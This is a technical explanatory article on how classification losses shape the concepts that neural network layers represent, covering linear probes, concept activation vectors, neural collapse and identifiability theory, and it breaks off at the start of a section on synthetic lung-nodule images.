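# How the training loss affects which concepts a neural network represents

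## Training objectives, concepts and linear probes

A neural network classifier learns by adjusting its weights to reduce the training loss, a number that scores the network's output against the correct label. Softmax cross-entropy is the standard loss for classification, but squared error and several other losses reach about the same accuracy on large photograph collections. Networks trained with different losses can still have quite different internal activations, which researchers examine to find out what a network has learned.

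Suppose an engineer trains the same image classifier twice on the same photographs, once with cross-entropy and once with squared error, and both versions identify the right animal in 77% of photographs. "Zebra" is one of the training classes, but no label mentions stripes. We can't infer from equal accuracy whether someone could detect stripes from the activations of both networks, because the two could output the same animal names while representing different information in their intermediate layers.

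A concept is any property of the input that a person can name and label, such as "striped", "red" or "has wheels", whether or not it is also a training class. The network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and each one represents the input as a list of numbers, its activations. The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer of the network, and $x$ denotes its activations. A final linear layer computes $z = Wx + b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$ is a bias. The entries of $z$ are the logits, one raw score per class. The loss acts directly only on the logits, so it affects how the hidden layers represent "striped" only indirectly.

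### The standard classification losses

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared nine objectives in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* and pointed out that each has a term that raises the logit of the correct class. Each also needs some way to limit the logits, because otherwise the network could lower its loss just by increasing all of them, and the objectives differ mainly in how they impose this limit.

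Softmax cross-entropy turns the logits into probabilities, by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and takes minus the log of the probability of the correct class. With $K$ classes and $z_c$ for the correct logit:

$$L = -z_c + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Softmax cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, and it only weakly limits their size. If three logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the first is for the correct class, the loss is 0.41. Doubling all three to 4, 2 and 0 lowers it to 0.14. Training therefore keeps increasing the scale of the logits, but with less and less force as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. The network can represent two zebra photographs quite differently as long as it clearly separates both from the other classes.

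Sigmoid cross-entropy treats the task as $K$ separate yes-or-no questions:

$$L = -z_c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left(1 + e^{z_k}\right)$$

The loss pushes the correct logit above zero and each wrong logit below zero independently. Adding the same constant to all the logits therefore changes the loss, which it doesn't under softmax.

Squared error sets a target value for each logit. Kornblith and colleagues used a version with two adjustable settings:

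$$L = \frac{1}{K}\left[\kappa\,(z_c - M)^2 + \sum_{k \neq c} z_k^2\right]$$

The target is $M$ for the correct logit and zero for the rest, while $\kappa$ sets how much the correct class counts relative to the others. The loss penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. Training therefore pushes every zebra photograph, easy or hard, towards the same logits, and so towards the same activations in every direction that the final layer reads.

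Label smoothing keeps the softmax but softens the labels. It takes a small share $\alpha$ of the target away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. With $p_k$ for the probability that the softmax gives to class $k$, and $p_c$ for that of the correct class:

$$L = -\log p_c \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second penalises the network for giving any class a probability close to zero. The loss is therefore lowest at a finite gap between the correct logit and each of the others. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, this gap is about 9.1.

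Cosine softmax keeps the cross-entropy formula and changes the logits. They now depend on the angle between the activations and each class's weight vector $W_k$:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{W_k^\top x}{\|W_k\|\,\|x\|} + b_k$$

The length of $x$ does not affect the logits. Ignoring the bias, they stay between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$, or between $-20$ and $20$ at a temperature $\tau$ of 0.05. A higher temperature narrows that range, and the network can then lower its loss only by turning each image's activations closer to its class vector and away from the others.

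Two other objectives differ more from the pattern. A contrastive loss compares examples with one another, and harmonic loss scores each class by an example's distance from that class's centre.

The formulas for squared error, label smoothing and cosine softmax at a high temperature all give some reason to expect zebra photographs to cluster together, which could remove a property that varies among zebras. But some of the penultimate activations' variation has no effect on the output. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) splits these activations into a part that the final layer's weight matrix $W$ uses and a part that $W$ maps to zero. The paper's image classifier has 192 penultimate activations and 100 classes, so at least 92 directions have no effect on its logits. The loss puts no direct pressure on a concept represented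 only in those directions, but training still changes how it is represented, because the earlier layers feed both parts. In the extreme case of neural collapse, where all training examples of a class share one penultimate vector, those directions would not preserve anything that varies within a class either. The formulas alone don't determine whether training preserves or removes such properties.

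### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

The usual instrument for finding out is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed as a kind of thermometer for hidden layers. For "striped" it works like this:

1. Collect photographs and label each one striped or not striped.
2. Run them through the trained network, with its weights frozen, and record the activations at the chosen layer.
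3. Fit a linear classifier to the recorded activations. This means finding weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for striped photographs and negative for the others. The boundary between the two sides is a flat surface, a hyperplane.
4. Measure its accuracy on labelled photographs that played no part in the fitting.

Training a probe doesn't change the network. Fitting a logistic probe is also a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

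Alain and Bengio mostly fitted their probes to the network's own classes, though they noted that any other labels would do. In ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, the probe's error on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. The error can fall even though a deeper layer can't contain more information about the photograph than the layer that feeds it, because a probe measures how easily a weighted sum can extract the information. The pixels of a zebra photograph contain the stripes in full, but not in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

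Step 4 is essential because accuracy on the training images can overstate how well a probe works. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted probes for 148 object concepts in a ResNet-50, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each. All 148 probes separated their training images perfectly, which is expected when there are far more activations than images. On new images, the average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

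A concept activation vector is the same thing seen as a direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, took a set of concept examples, sometimes as few as 30 pictures from a search engine, and a set of random pictures. They fitted a linear classifier between the two and kept the vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept. Then they put it to a further use. For a photograph of a zebra, they computed how fast the zebra logit rises when the activations move a little way along $v$:

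$$S(x) = \nabla z_{\text{zebra}}(x) \cdot v$$

where $x$ now stands for the activations at whichever layer is under study. The share of zebra photographs with a positive $S$ is the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"). Any random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and accepted a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5.

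### Available, prominent, used

"The network represents stripes" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A concept is *available* at a layer if a linear probe recovers it from held-out inputs. It is *prominent* if it accounts for a good share of the layer's variance or distance structure before any probe has reweighted the activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measure prominence by running the regression the other way round from a probe. They predict the activations $\phi$ from the value of the concept $f$ and report the share of variance this explains:

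$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\phi}_f - \phi\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi - \bar{\phi}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{\phi}_f$ is the best linear prediction and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average activation. Finally, the network *uses* the concept if changing it inside the network would change the output. Freiesleben (2023) includes this condition in his definition in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, where a part of a model represents a concept only if it activates together with the concept and removing or manipulating that part also changes the concept's role in the prediction.

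A probe's accuracy can't establish that a concept is prominent in the activations or that the network uses it, because the probe has its own weights. Suppose the class moves the activations by 10 units either way along one axis, and "striped" moves them by 0.1 along another, with no noise. A probe can recover "striped" without error by putting a large weight on the second axis, even though the concept explains only about 0.01% of the variance. If the final layer has zero weight on that axis, the network doesn't use the concept at the output.

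Real networks show the same gap. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered concepts with high accuracy although the concepts were irrelevant to the task. Testing whether a network uses a concept requires an intervention, such as deleting the probe's direction and checking whether the predictions change, or at least a gradient like Kim and colleagues' $S$. At the penultimate layer, however, the logits are a linear function of the activations (except with cosine softmax), so the gradient is the same for every photograph and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Comparing training losses at that layer therefore requires the size of $S$ as well as its sign.

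Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked both the availability of concepts and the loss's sensitivity to them. They fitted probes for 12 concepts, such as part of speech, at 19 points in the training of two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. For each probe, they computed what share of the loss gradient falls within its directions, compared with a random set of directions of the same size, and then subtracted the result for a control probe. Probe scores usually climbed and stayed high. The gradient share often peaked and fell back while the concept remained as easy to decode as before, which shows that the two curves measure different things. The gradient share's first clear peak came before the steepest rise in probe score for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. A low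 share late in training doesn't prove that the model has dropped the concept, because the predictions that depend on it may already be right.

A probe may detect a correlate of a concept rather than the concept itself, so even the claim that a concept is available needs some care. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a horse probe on images without horses, then trained a second probe using the false positives in place of horse images. Across all 148 concepts, probes trained this way scored 74% on the real concept, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". This is a problem for comparing losses. If one loss makes stripes harder to read but doesn't affect grassland, the accuracy of a "striped" probe trained on safari pictures may hardly change,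 because the probe could be relying on the grassland.

One remedy is a control task, which Wang and colleagues use following earlier work by Hewitt and Liang. They give each word type a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract its score from the original probe's. The difference is the part of the original score that memorising individual words can't explain. In image classifiers, the most troublesome correlate is the training class. A network that separates lorries from frogs will support a good "has wheels" probe even if it represents nothing further about wheels, so the probe needs to beat the label-only accuracy, which is the best score possible from the class alone.

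### What a fair comparison needs

The two networks should share their architecture and training data and differ only in the loss. Losses also have their own settings, such as $\kappa$ or $\tau$, and the effect of a badly chosen setting can be mistaken for a property of the loss. Kornblith and colleagues held out 50,046 ImageNet training images, trained three networks for every combination of settings, and used the held-out images to choose the settings and the stopping point. They then trained eight ResNet-50 networks per loss. Average accuracy ranged from 77.0% to 77.9% across the nine objectives, so a large gap in accuracy can't explain differences in what the hidden layers represent.

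Two networks trained with the same loss still differ if they start from different random weights. The difference between one cross-entropy network and one squared-error network may be no larger than this, so it is important to repeat the runs with each loss.

The comparison should also include an untrained network of the same architecture. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for handwritten digits before any training, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. Lampinen and colleagues could decode a simple feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. So if "red" can be decoded with 98% accuracy after training with either loss, the loss may not be the reason.

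The probe's own regularisation, the penalty on large weights that keeps it from overfitting, also affects the comparison. If a concept moves the activations by a distance $s$, the probe needs weights proportional to $1/s$ to separate examples with and without the concept by a fixed margin, and the usual squared (L2) penalty grows as $1/s^2$. Halving the scale of the activations therefore quadruples the penalty for the same separation. A single fixed penalty strength would make concepts look less available in whichever network has the smaller activations, even if their arrangement is identical. There is no reason to expect equal scales across losses, because cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits to grow, squared error pulls them towards a fixed target, and cosine softmax does not depend on the length of $x$. The activations also differ in sparsity. Kornblith and colleagues found that 92.8%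 of penultimate activations were non-zero under softmax cross-entropy, compared with fewer than 25% under squared error or cosine softmax. They chose the penalty strength for their linear classifiers on held-out data, which is the sensible way to handle differences in scale.

### Where the measurements go wrong

Concept vectors depend on the random examples used as the contrast. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild conditions that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. They checked this on images, tables, text and image-text models by computing 50 vectors at each value of $N$ from 10 to 300, and repeated the experiment ten times. The variance of TCAV scores often stops falling as $N$ grows. The score counts only the sign of $S$, and for images with a sensitivity near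 zero, that sign keeps changing even when the vector is stable. Averaging the score over $s$ independent runs reduces its variance in proportion to $1/s$. For concept vectors, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many random examples and a simpler estimator, the mean activation of the concept examples minus the mean of the random ones. For scores, they recommend several runs of modest size. A difference attributed to the training loss has to be larger than this sampling noise, and using the same random examples for both networks removes some of the noise.

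A probe's own training loss also affects the explanations computed from it. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a range of frozen pretrained networks, using either softmax or sigmoid cross-entropy. They then used standard attribution methods to map which parts of an image had influenced the probe's output. The sigmoid probes' maps fitted the object consistently better, although the frozen networks were the same. The researchers attribute this to the fact that softmax ignores a constant added to all logits. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore changes the weights and any explanation computed from them, without changing the predictions or the loss. They built two probes that were equivalent in this way and tested them on grids of images from different classes. The share of positive attribution that fell in the correct cell was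 65.7% for one probe and 11.9% for the other.

This shift can change the concept directions, but it doesn't affect probe accuracy because it leaves every prediction unchanged. Anyone comparing the weight vectors of a multi-class softmax probe across two networks should first remove the shared component. Wang and colleagues do this by subtracting the average weight vector before extracting their concept directions.

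Prominence has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the history of training as well as on what the network computes. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to report two features at once through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reported both with perfect accuracy on test data, and both features played the same part in the output. But the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the penultimate layer. Its share kept growing long after the networks had learned it, and grew fastest while they were learning the hard feature. When the activations were plotted along their two main directions of variation, they formed two clusters that followed only the easy feature, so someone looking at the plot would conclude that the network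 computes only that feature.

Learning order accounts for part of this. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, and the gap vanished once the researchers also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, to allow for the many ways of encoding a hard feature. Rarity also has an effect, since features present in 10% of the data took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it. The bias doesn't always favour easier features. Plain convolutional networks trained to report colour, texture and shape gave most variance to colour, the easiest of the three, while ResNets favoured shape, the slowest to learn. Lampinen and colleagues didn't vary the training loss, but a loss that changes the order in which a network learns features could plausibly change their prominence too, without changing what the network can do. A fall in prominence alone is therefore weak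 evidence that a network has lost a concept.

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk used passive probes, which are 256 random directions drawn before training and never adjusted. They recorded how strongly the activations along each direction correlated with a property of interest as training went on, and also fitted an ordinary linear regression probe at every checkpoint. In five networks trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the fitted probe's squared correlation with the property rose from 0.011 to 0.189, while that of the passive probes rose only from 0.0019 to 0.0023. When they trained the same architecture to fill in missing patches of the same photographs under a squared-error loss, the fitted probe's squared correlation rose from 0.062 to 0.201 and that of the passive probes rose from 0.0007 to 0.0048.

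The task changed along with the loss, so that contrast may not be due to the loss alone. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk leave open how much the task, the objective and the architecture each contribute. The property they tracked was how hard each example would be for the fully trained network, which is not a concept that a person could label in the picture.

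## What theory predicts about losses and concepts

Two sets of mathematical results about trained classifiers seem to conflict. According to the first, a classifier that trains for long enough ends up representing only the class of each training photograph, whether the loss is cross-entropy, squared error or one of several others. According to a more recent theorem, training with cross-entropy recovers the underlying factors that produced each photograph, including factors that vary within a class. The proofs make different assumptions about the data and the network.

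### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of image classifier with cross-entropy on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training well after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images, for 300 to 350 passes through the data in all. The loss is still above zero at that point, so the weights keep changing. The penultimate layer moved towards a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse:

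1. The activations of all the training images in a class converged on the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and equally far apart.
3. The final layer's weight vector for each class lined up with that class's average.
4. The network's decision came down to picking the class with the nearest average.

With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two class averages approaches $-1/(K-1)$, the widest spread that $K$ equally spaced directions can have. The averages of four classes would sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The average for cars would be no closer to the average for trucks than to the average for cats, even though people see cars and trucks as more similar.

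The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) concludes that collapse suppresses all information about an image other than its class and severely damages the information that tasks such as segmentation or image generation would need. This is correct for complete collapse, but the networks Papyan and colleagues measured were still approaching it.

### What a probe can recover after collapse

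Suppose a network sorts photographs into four equally frequent classes and has collapsed completely. All the cars share one list of activations, so any probe has to give the same answer for every car, and it can recover only what the class label implies. "Has wheels" survives intact because the class settles it. "Outdoors" varies within every class:

| Class | Has wheels | Share outdoors | Best single answer | Correct |
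|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | yes | 90% | outdoors | 90% |
| Truck | yes | 80% | outdoors | 80% |
| Cat | no | 30% | indoors | 70% |
| Dog | no | 40% | indoors | 60% |

Always answering "outdoors" would be right for 60% of the photographs. The best answer for each class is right for 75%, the average of the last column, and this is the label-only accuracy. If $q_c$ is the share of class $c$ that has the concept, then for equally frequent classes:

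$$\text{label-only accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\max(q_c,\; 1-q_c)$$

A probe that scores 82% on many held-out photographs must be separating some indoor photographs from outdoor ones of the same class, so within-class information survives. A score of 75% is harder to interpret, because the information may be gone or may be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. In this example, the best "outdoors" probe after collapse classifies every photograph the same way as the "has wheels" probe, with cars and trucks as positive and cats and dogs as negative. Someone who compared the 75% only with the 60% would conclude that the network represents the setting of a photograph, when it represents only the class.

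Collapse also makes every grouping of the classes linearly separable, including meaningless ones such as "car or cat". To see why, scale the class averages $\mu_c$ to length one and add up the averages of the $m$ classes in the group. Call the sum $w$. Its product with the average of a class inside the group is

$$w\cdot\mu_c = 1-\frac{m-1}{K-1} = \frac{K-m}{K-1},$$

which is positive, and its product with the average of a class outside the group is $-m/(K-1)$, which is negative. A probe with weights $w$ and no offset therefore separates the group perfectly. Four points at the corners of a square in a plane don't allow this, because no straight line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. Equally spaced classes do allow it because $K$ of them always span $K-1$ dimensions. It follows that a perfect "has wheels" probe is no evidence that the network has grouped cars with trucks, since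 "car or cat" would have done just as well.

The same geometry determines how prominent each concept is. In the four-class example, "has wheels" explains exactly a third of the variance in the collapsed activations, as does any other split of the classes into two pairs. "Outdoors" explains about 9%, all of it due to its correlation with the class.

### Four losses with the same optimum

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, asked whether this end point is peculiar to cross-entropy. They looked at label smoothing and at focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident:

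$$L = -(1-p_c)^{\gamma}\,\log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is again the probability of the correct class, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the loss concentrate more on hard examples.

A real network's activations depend on its weights in a complicated way, so the analysis uses a standard simplification called the unconstrained features model. In this model, the optimiser sets the penultimate activations of each training image directly, as though the earlier layers could produce any activations for any image. The loss also penalises large activations and large final-layer weights. These penalties stand in for weight decay, the penalty on large weights that most real training uses.

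Cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss each have a lower bound that depends on the total gap between the wrong logits and the correct one, and each loss reaches its bound only when all the wrong logits are equal. The optimum therefore has equal wrong logits. The penalties make one size of gap optimal, and the smallest penalty for producing that gap comes from giving every image of a class the same activations, parallel to that class's weight vector. With this argument, Zhou and colleagues proved that every global minimum has the collapsed form if the classes are balanced and the penultimate layer has more activations than there are classes. The proof doesn't cover squared error, but earlier work had reached a similar conclusion for that loss, with details that depend on how the final layer's bias is treated.

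Under the same simplification, cross-entropy, squared error and label smoothing have no bad local minima that could keep training from reaching the shared optimum. Wherever the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum, the loss curves downwards in some direction, so gradient descent can escape. For focal loss, the proof covers only the region where the correct class has a probability of at least 0.21.

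Zhou and colleagues also trained real networks with all four losses. In a double-width WideResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 for 800 passes, all measures of collapse fell to small values under every loss, and test accuracy was nearly the same. In narrower networks and shorter runs, accuracy differed between losses by amounts they describe as not negligible.

If two networks have collapsed, their activations on the training images differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Neither difference affects what a suitably tuned linear probe can recover or the share of variance a concept explains. The choice among these losses would therefore make no difference to any concept on those images at that layer. Zhou and colleagues ran no concept probes and explicitly left open whether the losses are also equivalent for transfer to new tasks.

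The equivalence may extend beyond these four losses. According to the summary in *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away, can lead to the same geometry. Zhou and colleagues mention several other losses designed to discourage within-class collapse and keep more varied features, and they don't expect those to share the optimum.

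### Why trained networks still differ

Most networks stop well short of the optimum. *The Sign Code* (2026) measured the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them in fully connected networks of different widths and depths, after 80 passes through a dataset of photographed house numbers. A ratio below 0.1 would indicate meaningful collapse. In most of the networks it was above 1, so photographs of the same digit still differed more than the digits' averages did.

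Two networks whose training stops early can differ because they approach the optimum at different speeds under different losses. When the correct class has a probability of 0.9, cross-entropy is 0.105. Focal loss with $\gamma = 3$, the setting Zhou and colleagues used, is a thousand times smaller. An easy zebra photograph therefore has very little effect on training under focal loss once the network classifies it with confidence, while squared error keeps pulling its logits towards a fixed target. The strength of weight decay also matters. Without weight decay, the activations and weights tend to grow without limit under cross-entropy, so there is no finite optimum to reach. On ImageNet, Kornblith and colleagues found large differences between losses in how tightly the classes cluster.

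In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) bound how far a network can be from collapse. They studied a three-layer network trained with squared error and, unlike the unconstrained features model, accounted for the actual inputs. Any point with a small training loss and a small gradient is close to within-class collapse, and how close depends on the size of both. The remaining loss and gradient are therefore worth reporting in any comparison of losses, because they indicate how large within-class differences can still be in each network.

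A probe can still detect small within-class differences. In the earlier example, "striped" stayed readable although it explained only about 0.01% of the variance. Collapse makes a concept less prominent long before the concept becomes unavailable, and experiments on CIFAR and similar datasets have recovered finer structure from networks that look collapsed.

The theorems also concern only the training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that test images don't collapse in the same way. They also found several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance, both on test images and after transfer to another task, whereas Papyan and colleagues had reported that accuracy on new images improves during the late phase of training.

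Someone comparing losses therefore needs to fit and test the probe on photographs that the network did not see in training. If the network's representations of its training photographs have collapsed, a probe fitted on them has no within-class differences from which to learn "outdoors". It could then miss a direction that separates indoor from outdoor cars among new photographs.

### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

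Identifiability theory is about whether a learner can recover the hidden factors behind its data. *Position* (2025), which argues for wider use of the theory in machine learning, explains it with the example of a renderer that produces photographs. To make a picture of a red car, the renderer needs the class "car", the colour "red" and values for the car's position. These inputs are the hidden factors, and the learner is a network that is given only the finished pictures. The renderer and the distribution of its inputs together form the data-generating process.

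Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that an ordinary classifier can do this under certain conditions. Let $u$ be the list of $d$ hidden factors behind an image, scaled to length one so that it is a point on a sphere. Each class has its own direction $a_c$ on the sphere, and all classes are equally frequent. The factors of an image from class $c$ follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve wrapped around the sphere:

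$$p(u \mid c) \propto e^{\rho\, a_c\cdot u}$$

A larger concentration $\rho$ packs the images more closely around their class direction. The classes overlap, so the same $u$ can come from a car or a truck, with different probabilities. The renderer must turn different factors into different images. There must also be at least $d+1$ classes, with directions spread out enough to cover all $d$ dimensions.

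Now train a network with $d$ penultimate activations to the global minimum of the expected cross-entropy, averaged over all the images that the renderer could produce. Write $x(u)$ for the activations of an image with factors $u$. The theorem states that $x(u)$ is a linear function of $u$, so a linear probe can recover every factor exactly. The proof goes as follows:

1. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true probability of each class given the image.
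2. By Bayes' rule, with equally frequent classes, the true probability of class $c$ is proportional to $e^{\rho\, a_c\cdot u}$.
3. The network's probability for class $c$ is proportional to $e^{W_c\cdot x(u)}$, where $W_c$ is the final layer's weight vector for that class (the proof leaves out the bias). Dividing the probabilities of two classes and taking logarithms gives

$$(W_c - W_k)\cdot x(u) = \rho\,(a_c - a_k)\cdot u$$

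4. This holds for every pair of classes. The differences $a_c - a_k$ cover all $d$ dimensions, so the equations determine $x(u)$ completely, and the only solution is an invertible linear function of $u$.

When classes overlap, images of the same class can have different odds of belonging to it. For example, one photograph of a car might have odds of 9 to 1 of being a car rather than a truck, and another might have odds of 99 to 1. To give both odds correctly, the network needs a gap of 2.2 between the car and truck logits for the first photograph and 4.6 for the second. The two photographs can't share one point in the penultimate layer, because a linear final layer would then give them the same logits.

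### How well the theorem holds up in experiments

Reizinger and colleagues first generated data that matched their assumptions and measured how much of the variance in the true factors a linear map could recover from the activations. With five factors, 100 classes and $\rho = 10$, the map recovered 99.8%. This fell to 97.2% with ten factors and 82.1% with twenty. With five factors, raising $\rho$ to 50, which makes the classes overlap much less, reduced it to 65.5%. The theorem still applies, but the researchers suggest that a network can get close to the minimum loss using coarse features, and the remaining gradient is then too weak to overcome the noise of training. Replacing the assumed distribution with a normal distribution made almost no difference (99.6%), while a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, gave 85.4%.

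They then trained classifiers to predict only the object's category on five sets of object images, most of them computer-generated, in which every factor is known. They tested whether a linear decoder could recover the other factors. On Shapes 3D, the correlation between the predicted and true size of the object was 0.21 from the raw pixels and 0.99 from a ResNet-18. On photographs of a robot arm's workspace, the correlation for vertical position rose from 0.44 to 0.71. Some gains were smaller because the pixels already gave good predictions. For horizontal position in dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on black, the correlation rose from 0.92 to 0.99.

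These results are good evidence that factors which vary within a class can survive training with cross-entropy, but weaker evidence that the theorem explains why. The theorem would need at least four classes, because size and position already make three factors, and dSprites has only three shapes. The comparison also lacks an untrained ResNet-18.

The last test used ImageNet-X, human annotations of how ImageNet photographs differ from what is typical, for example in brightness, texture or shape. Linear classifiers on both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer predicted most of the 17 factors significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some factors, such as "darker" and "brighter", could also be predicted from the raw pixels or an untrained network. But Reizinger and colleagues don't report how accurately the class label alone predicts each factor, and a fully collapsed network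 would also beat 50% on any factor more common in some classes than in others.

### How both results can be true

Neural collapse describes the minimum of the loss on a finite training set, where each photograph has a single label. A large enough network can learn all the labels, so it minimises the loss by classifying every car photograph in the set as a car with certainty, rather than with odds of, say, 9 to 1. The identifiability theorem describes the minimum over an unlimited supply of new images from overlapping classes. The network can't memorise the labels of these images, and the degree of uncertainty about each label carries information about the factors.

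The collapse theorem also requires more penultimate activations than classes, whereas the identifiability theorem requires at least one more class than activations. A standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 2,048 activations and 1,000 classes, meets the collapse theorem's requirement. Training on a huge, ambiguous dataset without repeating it many times is closer to the identifiability theorem's setting, which is one reason similar theory has been popular for language models that predict the next word.

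Real image classifiers fall somewhere between the two. Training for hundreds of passes on clean labels should move a classifier towards collapse, while stopping early should make it more likely to keep the graded differences.

Reizinger and colleagues prove and test their result only for cross-entropy. The choice of loss enters at the first step of the proof, and the same calculation gives different answers for other losses. With squared error at $\kappa = 1$, the expected loss is lowest when each logit equals $M$ times the probability of its class. The logits then follow the probabilities themselves, which aren't a linear function of the factors. Label smoothing moves the optimal probabilities away from 0 and 1, and this also bends the relationship. The table gives the optimal gap between the car and truck logits for three photographs in a two-class problem:

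| Chance that it is a car | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Squared error ($M = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.93 | 0.998 |

The three photographs are almost evenly spaced in terms of the hidden factors, and cross-entropy keeps them that way. Under label smoothing, the distance between the first and second photographs is about six times the distance between the second and third, and under squared error it is ten times. Both losses squeeze the clear-cut members of a class together without erasing their differences, so the underlying factors should be harder to read with a linear probe. These predictions apply to an ideal optimum that no finite training run reaches.

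### Factors that the labels don't depend on

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, extended the theorem to networks of other widths and to factors with other distributions, again for cross-entropy only. They start from the assumption that the true log-odds of the classes are linear in the factors. The class labels may depend on only some of the factors, or on a few combinations of them. If the penultimate layer has at least as many activations as there are such combinations, then at the optimum

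$$x(u) = A\,u + \nu(u)$$

where $A$ is a matrix that preserves every combination that affects the class odds, and $\nu(u)$ is a remainder that the final layer ignores, which can be zero, or nonlinear, or full of information about the photograph.

This narrows the guarantee considerably. With $K$ classes, at most $K-1$ independent combinations can affect the odds, so the four-class network has to preserve at most three. If being outdoors makes a photograph more likely to show a truck than a car, the network has to keep some trace of it, though perhaps mixed with other factors. If being outdoors doesn't affect the class odds once the other factors are known, the theorem does not determine whether a probe could find it.

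When the penultimate layer is too narrow, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt checked this with eight relevant dimensions and layers of two to ten activations. With fewer than eight activations, a nonlinear encoder always matched the true class probabilities better than a linear one. With eight or more, both matched them almost perfectly. Zhou and Klindt also proved that it can be possible to recover more factors than the classifier has relevant dimensions if only a few factors are active in any one image. This requires a method that searches for sparse solutions, and an ordinary linear probe would miss them.

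*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) makes a more general objection to inferring concepts from a network's performance. A property of the hidden layer follows from a network's predictions only if it is the same in every network that makes those predictions, and the readability of "outdoors" is not. If we add to the collapsed four-class network an activation that is 1 for outdoor photographs and 0 for indoor ones, and give it zero weight in the final layer, the network's outputs and loss on every photograph don't change, but the accuracy of an "outdoors" probe rises from 75% to 100%.

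This objection doesn't apply to the proof for the collapsed optimum, because the proof includes a penalty on the size of the activations, so an extra activation that doesn't help predict the class only increases the loss. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the weights and affects the activations only indirectly, so in a real network the extra activation might increase the loss very little. Sevetlidis also compared classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, and found that different constraints on the hidden layer could lead to measurably different representations at similar accuracy.

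## Cross-entropy against contrastive loss on synthetic lung nodule images

In ordinary photographs, nobody can list all the properties that a classifier might use to tell the classes apart. In *The Effect of the Loss on Generalization*, Baltatzis, Le Folgoc and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by generating images whose classes could differ in only three ways. They trained one network with cross-entropy and another with a contrastive loss. Both classified the training images perfectly, but they relied on different properties.

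The images imitate a task from radiology. Lung nodules with a spiky outline are often malignant, while smooth ones are more often benign. Baltatzis and colleagues drew one shape of each kind by hand and produced the rest by randomly moving, stretching and bending the two drawings. They varied the nodule's average brightness from 110 to 200 in steps of 10 and kept the background the same.

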